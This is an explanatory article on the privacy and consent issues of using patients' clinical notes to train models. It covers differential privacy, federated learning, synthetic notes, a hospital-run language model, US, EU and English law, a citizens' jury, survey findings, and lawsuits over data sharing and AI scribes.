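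To train a neural network privately, software usually limits how much each training example can change the model and adds noise at every step. This can greatly reduce accuracy. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, compared four ways of training small models to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. The best private method, which used a privately trained model to train another, kept at most 63% of the performance of ordinary training. Membership inference did no better than chance, but the formal guarantee was weak. At the stricter of the two settings where this method performed best, ε was 4, which allows a result to be up to about 55 times as probable with a patient's data in the training set as without it.

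A claim that a model is "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of ε. It also matters whether the guarantee covers all of a patient's notes or only one, because a single-note guarantee gives much less protection to a patient with 20 notes. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, has published guidelines for evaluating such guarantees.

### Leaving the notes where they are, or inventing new ones

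Several hospitals can train a model together without pooling their notes, a method called federated learning. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients' notes and sends only the resulting changes to a central computer, which combines them. With naive Bayes, the hospitals would send only their word counts, and the totals would be the same as if they had pooled the notes.

This avoids creating one large collection of notes for someone to steal. But the combined table could still contain one "Lindqvist", and a combined neural network can still memorise text. The changes that hospitals send can leak information too, a risk that *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) examines. Hospitals can add differential privacy to federated learning, but this reduces accuracy, as already described.

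Another option is to share synthetic notes, which a model writes after training on real ones. A synthetic note describes no actual patient, but the model may have copied parts of it from someone's record. The review *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (2025) calls memorisation the most crucial privacy concern and recommends removing identifiers before training the model.

Training the generator with differential privacy addresses this more directly. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) reports that models trained on the resulting synthetic notes performed about as well as models trained on real ones. In Dufour and Duncan's work, however, private synthetic notes did worse than their best method. A hospital should test a classifier trained on synthetic notes against its own real notes before relying on it.

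### Running the model inside the hospital

All of these methods protect the patients whose notes trained the model, but not a patient whose note a doctor pastes into a finished model on an outside company's servers. The hospital can avoid sending that note to the company by running the model on its own computers.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels runs a language model on its own network. The hospital installed Qwen3-235B, a general model that anyone can download, on a $400,000 server that it also uses for other projects. Griot and colleagues estimate that a smaller model could run on hardware costing less than $50,000. When a clinician asks a question, software retrieves up to 20 of the patient's internal documents and gives them to the model. The software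 can retrieve only what that clinician already has permission to see, and no patient data leave the hospital's network.

Between May and October 2025, 1,028 staff and students had 14,910 conversations with the system. In an earlier trial with 28 physicians, a quarter of the conversations were about possible diagnoses. One physician asked what might explain a patient's low oxygen level, and the model suggested tuberculosis, which the team had not considered. The study didn't measure whether the system improved care. The interface keeps past conversations, so the hospital has another set of sensitive text to protect.

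The Brussels model could use patients' notes without having been trained on them. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its notes, running it locally keeps outsiders away but doesn't stop staff from recovering memorised text. A billing clerk who can't open a patient's record could still give the model the patient's appointment details, which were enough to reveal diagnoses in Ronaghi and colleagues' test. Retrieving notes when a clinician needs them keeps the record system's permissions in force, so it is safer when a general model is accurate enough.

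## Whose permission is needed to use patients' narratives?

Whose permission is needed depends mainly on what the note is used for. A doctor might run the feverish teacher's note through a classifier to decide on treatment. The hospital might later train a new classifier on the same note, or pass it to a software company. Any use other than the patient's own care is called secondary use, and stricter rules apply to it. The table outlines the rules as of late 2026.

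| Use of the note | United States (HIPAA) | European Union (GDPR) | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the patient | No separate permission | No separate consent, if staff have a duty of secrecy | Implied consent |
| Training a model on past notes | Patient's permission, an ethics-board waiver, a limited data set or de-identified notes; some in-house projects need none of these | Explicit consent, or a research exemption in EU or national law | Consent, official approval to go without it, or anonymised notes |
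| Passing notes to a company | A contract to work for the hospital; for the company's own purposes, usually de-identified notes or the patient's permission | A contract to work for the hospital; for its own purposes, the company needs its own legal basis | As in the EU, plus a duty of confidence |

### Reading a note to help the patient

HIPAA lets hospitals use records for treatment, payment and their own operations without asking the patient each time. According to *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, an article on US health law, an outside company that runs the software must sign a business associate agreement, which obliges it to protect the notes.

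The GDPR prohibits using health data by default, with an exception for care by professionals with a duty of secrecy. A European hospital therefore doesn't normally need consent to use software to read a note for the patient's own care, though it must tell patients how it uses their data. The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and its courts also recognise an older duty of confidence. English hospitals assume that patients who seek treatment agree to share their information with the people treating them.

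These rules rely on people being honest about why they want a record. In March 2026 the US company GuardDog Telehealth admitted that it had never provided the remote care it was set up for and had passed patients' records to law firms. The admission appears in *Defendant GuardDog Telehealth Admits to Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026) by Epic, which makes record software and was one of the companies suing GuardDog.

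### Training on past notes in the United States

The influenza detectors that researchers exchanged between Pittsburgh and Utah were built from patients' notes without the patients' consent. *A study of the transferability of influenza case detection systems* states, "No consent was given," and adds that the data were de-identified and that ethics boards at both institutions approved the research.

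In the US, these boards are called institutional review boards (IRBs). HHS's *Research*, guidance last revised in 2003, explains that an IRB can waive the need for patients' permission under HIPAA if the research meets three conditions:

- The risk to privacy is minimal. Researchers must have plans to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible, and must promise in writing not to reuse or share the records, with a few exceptions.
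- The research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver.
- The research could not practicably go ahead without the identifiable information.

The influenza study used about 510,000 emergency visits from 2008 to 2011, so asking every patient for permission would have been very difficult. The paper doesn't specify which legal route the study took. A waiver may have covered the work on the original notes, but HIPAA also lets hospitals use de-identified notes for research without permission or a waiver. Separate federal rules govern consent to take part in research. *IRB Approval Criteria Guidance*, from UTC, a university in Tennessee, lists the conditions for waiving that consent alongside HIPAA's conditions for waiving permission. Both sets require minimal risk.

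Another option is a limited data set, from which the hospital removes certain direct identifiers. The researchers must sign an agreement not to identify or contact anyone. Patients would probably never learn that their records were shared this way. They can ask for a list of certain disclosures from the past six years, but limited data sets don't appear on it. For research under a waiver involving at least 50 records, the hospital may list only the studies that might have included the patient.

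A hospital may not need any of these routes if it trains a model only to improve its own services. HIPAA defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) considers it a central question whether AI development meets that definition. Two hospitals could therefore train the same classifier on similar notes, and only the one that set out to publish its findings might need a waiver. This difference is hard to justify from a patient's point of view, since the privacy risk could be the same.

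New US rules are coming, but the main changes reported so far concern patients' access to their records and the sharing of records for care. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) lists a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records, free transfers to health apps and easier sharing with social services. Hospitals must comply by 19 July 2027, according to *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026).

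A Senate bill deals more directly with AI training. It would require HHS to write rules on how HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard applies to information that trains AI. A committee approved the bill in August 2026, according to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, a post by the health data company Sahha. For an influenza classifier, such rules might raise the question of whether developers need whole notes or only the symptoms.

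### Training on past notes in Europe and the UK

The GDPR allows health research without consent if EU or national law provides for it and includes suitable safeguards. National laws differ, so a project that is lawful without consent in one country may need it in another.

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, should make the rules more uniform. Hospitals will have to make many kinds of health data available for approved secondary uses, including research and training algorithms. Applicants will need a permit from a public body and will work on the data in a secure environment. They will not be allowed to use it for advertising or to set insurance terms. Patients will be able to opt out without giving a reason, though countries may override the opt-out for some public-interest purposes. Most of these rules apply only from March 2029, so until then hospitals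 must rely on the GDPR and national law.

In England, researchers usually need each patient's consent to see identifiable notes, because of the duty of confidence. The alternative is approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which sets the duty aside for a particular project after an independent committee advises on it. Patients can also register a national opt-out from the use of their confidential information for research and planning. The opt-out generally doesn't cover information that has already been anonymised.

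Ford, Oswald and colleagues (2020) point out in *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* that UK organisations holding patient data rarely share free text, even though data regulations don't distinguish it from codes. One major database of family doctors' records stopped supplying free text in 2016. Ford and colleagues suggest that these organisations fear public disapproval as well as fines and a risk they can't measure.

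### Passing notes or models to a company

HIPAA permits a company to process notes for a hospital under a business associate agreement, but that permission may not cover using them to improve the company's own product. *From Algorithm to Exam Room* warns that training a commercial model won't necessarily count as treatment, payment or operations. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) goes further and advises that organisations cannot rely on identifiable records to train a general-purpose model. It recommends de-identified data where possible, or a closed system with suitable permissions.

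The GDPR makes a similar distinction. A company that follows the hospital's instructions is a "processor", but it needs its own legal basis if it uses the notes for its own purposes.

Sharing a trained model instead of the notes doesn't automatically avoid these rules. The EU's privacy regulators said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A hospital would have to show that people are very unlikely to recover patients' details from the model, and this is probably much harder to show for a text-generating model than for a word table.

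### What makes a narrative different

The teacher's note contains information about three people, and only one of them was the patient. The teacher's mother may not know that the hospital has a record of her tuberculosis, and the husband appears only because of his job. If the hospital asked for permission to use the note, it would ask only the teacher.

Notes also contain clinicians' opinions. A doctor may have written that a patient seemed evasive, as a reminder to ask again, without expecting a researcher or a program to read it years later. Ford and colleagues consulted members of the public, who worried that researchers would misinterpret such judgements and offhand comments.

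US law gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which HIPAA defines as a mental health professional's notes on a counselling conversation, kept separate from the rest of the patient's record. With a few exceptions, the patient must authorise their disclosure, even to another clinician treating the patient. The exceptions include some legal proceedings and disclosures required by law, according to the Military Health System's *Psychotherapy Notes* (2021). HHS's *Does HIPAA provide extra protections* explains that the notes are the therapist's personal notes and that other people typically don't need them for care.

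This protection doesn't cover diagnoses, symptoms, treatment plans, medication, or anything else kept in the ordinary record. If a therapist writes about a patient's drinking in a progress note, that note generally has the same protection under HIPAA as a note about a sprained ankle. An AI scribe could weaken the protection if it puts into the ordinary record details of a session that a therapist might have kept in separate notes.

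### Would patients say less?

A patient who knows that their notes may be used to train a model might not mention drug use or an abortion. This would harm the patient's care and make the classifier less accurate. If a patient falsely denies injecting drugs, the classifier will use the denial as evidence.

The evidence for this is mostly opinion. Ford and colleagues' participants listed it among their main concerns. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), a social worker in Los Angeles says many patients with HIV or another sensitive condition don't want the condition in their chart at all. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a therapist in Oakland, believes recording a session changes how the patient behaves.

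These views are plausible, but neither clinician measured what patients held back. The views also concern the record and the recording of visits, and patients may care much less about a classifier that counts words in old notes. Researchers could measure the effect by telling some patients before a visit that their notes may train a model, telling others only afterwards, and comparing what each group discloses about subjects such as alcohol and drugs.

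### What eighteen people in Brighton decided

Most surveys about health data don't include questions specifically about free text, and few people know enough about it to have a settled opinion. Ford and colleagues therefore held a citizens' jury, in which members of the public hear evidence and discuss it before they vote. They chose 18 jurors from 227 applicants so that the group roughly matched England's population in sex, age, ethnicity and education, and reflected the views on sharing data found in a national poll. The jurors met for three days and received £300 each. They heard from five neutral experts, a researcher who argued for sharing free text and a confidentiality campaigner who argued for caution.

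The jurors then considered an invented patient, Tom, who has diabetes and later hears voices. A university wants his records and those of similar patients. The table shows how the jurors voted on whether the clinics should release them.

| What the university would receive | Yes | Only if patients can opt out | Only if patients opt in | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes about diabetes | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
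| Free text about diabetes | 4 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Free text about mental health | 4 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

No juror voted against releasing the free text, but more jurors wanted an opt-out for it than for codes. Some explained that text is more sensitive, may mention other people and may still contain identifiers. The jurors didn't treat mental health text differently from text about diabetes.

The jury also voted on a scenario very close to training a classifier. A medical student would code anonymised text, a health professional would check the codes, and developers would use the result to build a program that codes other records. All 18 jurors supported it, 10 of them strongly.

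The jurors wanted patients to know who would use their text, for what purpose and with what protection. They also asked that patients have a role in ethics decisions and that anonymisation and security keep improving. They offered these as suggestions, not conditions, so the study can't show whether they would withdraw their support if nobody acted on them.

After three days of evidence, 12 of the 18 jurors changed their answer about sharing their own records. Seven became more willing and five less, though all the jurors were at least fairly willing by the end. Three jurors thought the information had been biased in favour of using free text.

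Eighteen people are too few to represent the country, and the organisers deliberately left out commercial uses. The votes are therefore reasonable evidence that informed people can accept university research on their notes, but little evidence of whether they would accept a company using them. An earlier pair of juries in Manchester reached a similar result for health data in general: 33 of 34 people were in favour, and most preferred an opt-out. In a later review, Ford and colleagues describe a second discussion about free text, in which members of the public also called for transparency, along with consistent standards.

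### What Americans want to be told

The Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults in June 2026 about AI in their own care. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 72% thought it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them when AI is used. The table shows how many wanted to know about particular uses.

| Use of AI | Should tell the patient |
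|---|---|
| Making a diagnosis | 81% |
| Analysing scans | 81% |
| Explaining laboratory results | 80% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% |

Just over half (53%) felt they had little or no say over whether their provider used AI, and 63% wanted more say. Only 16% said a provider had used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure.

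A hospital that uses a classifier to suggest diagnoses could easily meet the main demand by telling patients, even where the law doesn't require their consent. That would still not be asking their permission, and Pew's questions didn't cover training models on old notes.

### Two disputes over records sent to Google companies

In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave identifiable records on about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to sudden kidney injury. The hospitals argued that sharing the records was part of patients' direct care, so consent was implied. But most of these patients never had a kidney injury, and DeepMind used the records to test the app before clinicians relied on it.

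The UK's data protection regulator ruled in 2017 that the hospitals had broken the law, partly because patients had not been told enough about this use and would not have expected it. The regulator did not fine the hospitals but required changes. The app applied a standard formula to blood tests and was not a machine-learning model, so the ruling depended on why the data was shared rather than on the technology.

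A former patient later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people in the dataset. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024 because such a claim could use only the facts that everyone shared, and some people's records might have contained almost nothing private.

The American dispute was over records, including free-text notes, that the University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google for research on predicting outcomes such as death and readmission. The records covered adult patients from 2009 to 2016. The hospital had removed names and other identifiers but left in the dates of service. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued in 2019. He argued that Google could identify patients by combining the dates with its data on people's movements, and that the hospital had in effect sold the records because it received a licence to use the resulting models.

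A federal appeals court dismissed *Dinerstein v. Google* in 2023 because the plaintiff hadn't shown a concrete injury. He didn't claim that Google had tried to identify him, and its contract with the hospital forbade this. The court therefore never decided whether the hospital should have shared notes containing dates without patients' permission.

Such cases are difficult to win in US federal courts because patients must show an injury, and a patient may never find out what a company did with a note. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Health Defeats Patients’ Suit Over Google Data Sharing* (2026) reports that a case about patient portals failed partly for the same reason in April 2026. Checks before the data leave the hospital probably protect patients better than the chance to sue afterwards.

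### Consent to a recording

AI scribes have led to new lawsuits because they record everything said in a visit, including things a doctor would never have written down. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. Patients there can also claim fixed damages without proving a financial loss, an advantage Dinerstein didn't have.

*Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that Jose Saucedo discovered from his clinical notes that a San Diego clinic had recorded his visit. According to his lawsuit, the notes included a statement that he had been told about the recording and had consented, which he denies. The suit claims that the scribe, made by Abridge, inserted such statements automatically. If so, this is the templated text problem in a legal setting, since the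 record documents a conversation that never took place. Holland & Knight (2026) mention a second California case with a similar allegation.

According to the suit's estimate, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. The fixed damages are $5,000 per violation, according to Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), the complaint in a similar case against two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. At one violation per patient, the damages for 100,000 patients would be $500 million, so hospitals have a strong financial reason to ask permission properly.

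Patients have also sued outside California. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. In Ohio, a parent claims that Dayton Children's Hospital let Abridge use recordings of children's visits to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations, according to *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026).

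A vendor's right to reuse recordings may matter even if the vendor never uses it. In a 2025 case about Google's customer-service software, a federal judge in California let a wiretapping claim proceed because Google was capable of using the calls for its own benefit, as Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains. If courts apply this reasoning to scribes, a hospital would be safer with a contract and a system that prevent reuse than with a vendor's assurance that it doesn't reuse recordings.

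Patients may find it hard to check the note against the recording. A judge in Washington state ruled that a recording serves an administrative purpose, much like a doctor's handwritten notes, and that the patient had no right to it. AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* calls this one of the first such rulings in the country. Other states may decide differently.

Even when clinicians ask, patients may not feel free to refuse. The Markup reports that Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, uses Abridge in mental health care. Several clinicians said that the consent process didn't explain where recordings went or who could hear them. Marcucci-Morris, who represents staff in negotiations with Kaiser, said that patients feel guilty about refusing because they hear that the tool reduces burnout and gives doctors more time with their families. Another Kaiser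 social worker, Ligia Pacheco, refused to be recorded at her own appointment, noticed the doctor's discomfort and later changed doctors. Kaiser told reporters that it records nobody without consent, keeps recordings for at most 14 days and doesn't use the data to train AI.

*Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026), from EPIC, a US privacy group unconnected with the software company Epic, quotes a lawyer who argues that consent should be separate from other paperwork, repeated over time and easy to withdraw. This seems reasonable for recordings, because the patient is already in the room and asking takes less than a minute. A hospital could also ask separately about using the recording to improve the vendor's product, so that a patient can help the doctor without helping the company.

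### Asking first, offering an opt-out, or using notes without consent

The case for individual consent is that patients told their stories to get treatment and haven't agreed to help build software. The main practical objection to requiring it is selection bias, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse or never reply. Asking patients is also much harder for old notes than for new ones.

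Suppose a hospital trains a classifier for hepatitis C, and 60 of its 100 patients with the disease inject drugs, compared with 5% of other patients. A note that mentions injecting is 12 times as likely for a patient with the disease. If half of the 60 refuse to let their notes be used and everyone else agrees, the training data will include 30 such patients out of 70, and a mention of injecting will be only about 8.6 times as likely. The classifier would underestimate the risk for patients who inject drugs, who need the test most.

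Supporters of consent can reply that patients have a right to refuse even if this biases the data, and that researchers can sometimes measure the bias by comparing basic statistics for patients who agreed and patients who refused. But those statistics also come from patients' records, and they may not show that the people who refused had different stories. Consent therefore works best for small studies, recordings and unusually sensitive notes.

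An opt-out keeps most patients in the data and still lets those who object leave. But many patients won't know it exists, and people who have never heard of a project haven't agreed to it just because they didn't opt out. The remedy is to inform patients properly, for example with the posters, leaflets and simple opt-out route that Ford and colleagues propose. A hospital could check whether this works by asking a sample of patients if they know about the scheme. If hardly any do, a low opt-out rate isn't evidence that patients approve.

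If the teacher opts out after a naive Bayes classifier has been trained, the hospital can subtract the note's words from the classifier's counts. A neural network has no such counts, so reliably removing one patient's influence usually means retraining it. Hospitals should therefore tell patients about the use of their notes before training starts, and explain what opting out later can achieve.

The argument for using notes without giving patients a choice is strongest when leaving some out would put others at risk. An outbreak detector that excludes everyone who objects may miss the first cluster of cases, and it needs only daily counts, not readable stories. The case for research is less urgent but still substantial. *The Potential of Research Drawing on Clinical Free Text to Bring Benefits* collects UK studies that could help patients, partly because members of the public had asked about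 the benefits.

Patients may lose trust when they discover how their notes were used. Ford and colleagues cite the view that care.data, an earlier English data-sharing scheme, failed because the public never accepted it, even though it was meant to serve them. Supporters of using notes without individual consent reply that independent review, secure access and a public list of projects can earn trust. This argument is more convincing for a hospital's own research than for a company's product, since patients may reasonably ask why they should give a company their notes for free.

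On present evidence, a well-publicised opt-out seems the best default for research on old notes. More of the Brighton jurors chose it for free text than any other option, and it causes less selection bias than asking everyone to opt in. Hospitals should ask each patient before they record visits or let a company reuse identifiable notes. They should use notes without offering patients a choice only where leaving people out would endanger others, as in outbreak detection.

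None of these approaches gives the teacher's mother a say. Removing any mention of her tuberculosis from the note would protect her privacy, but the classifier would lose a useful clue. The hospital could instead change "mother" to "close contact" before training, which would keep the medical information and make it harder to tell who was ill.
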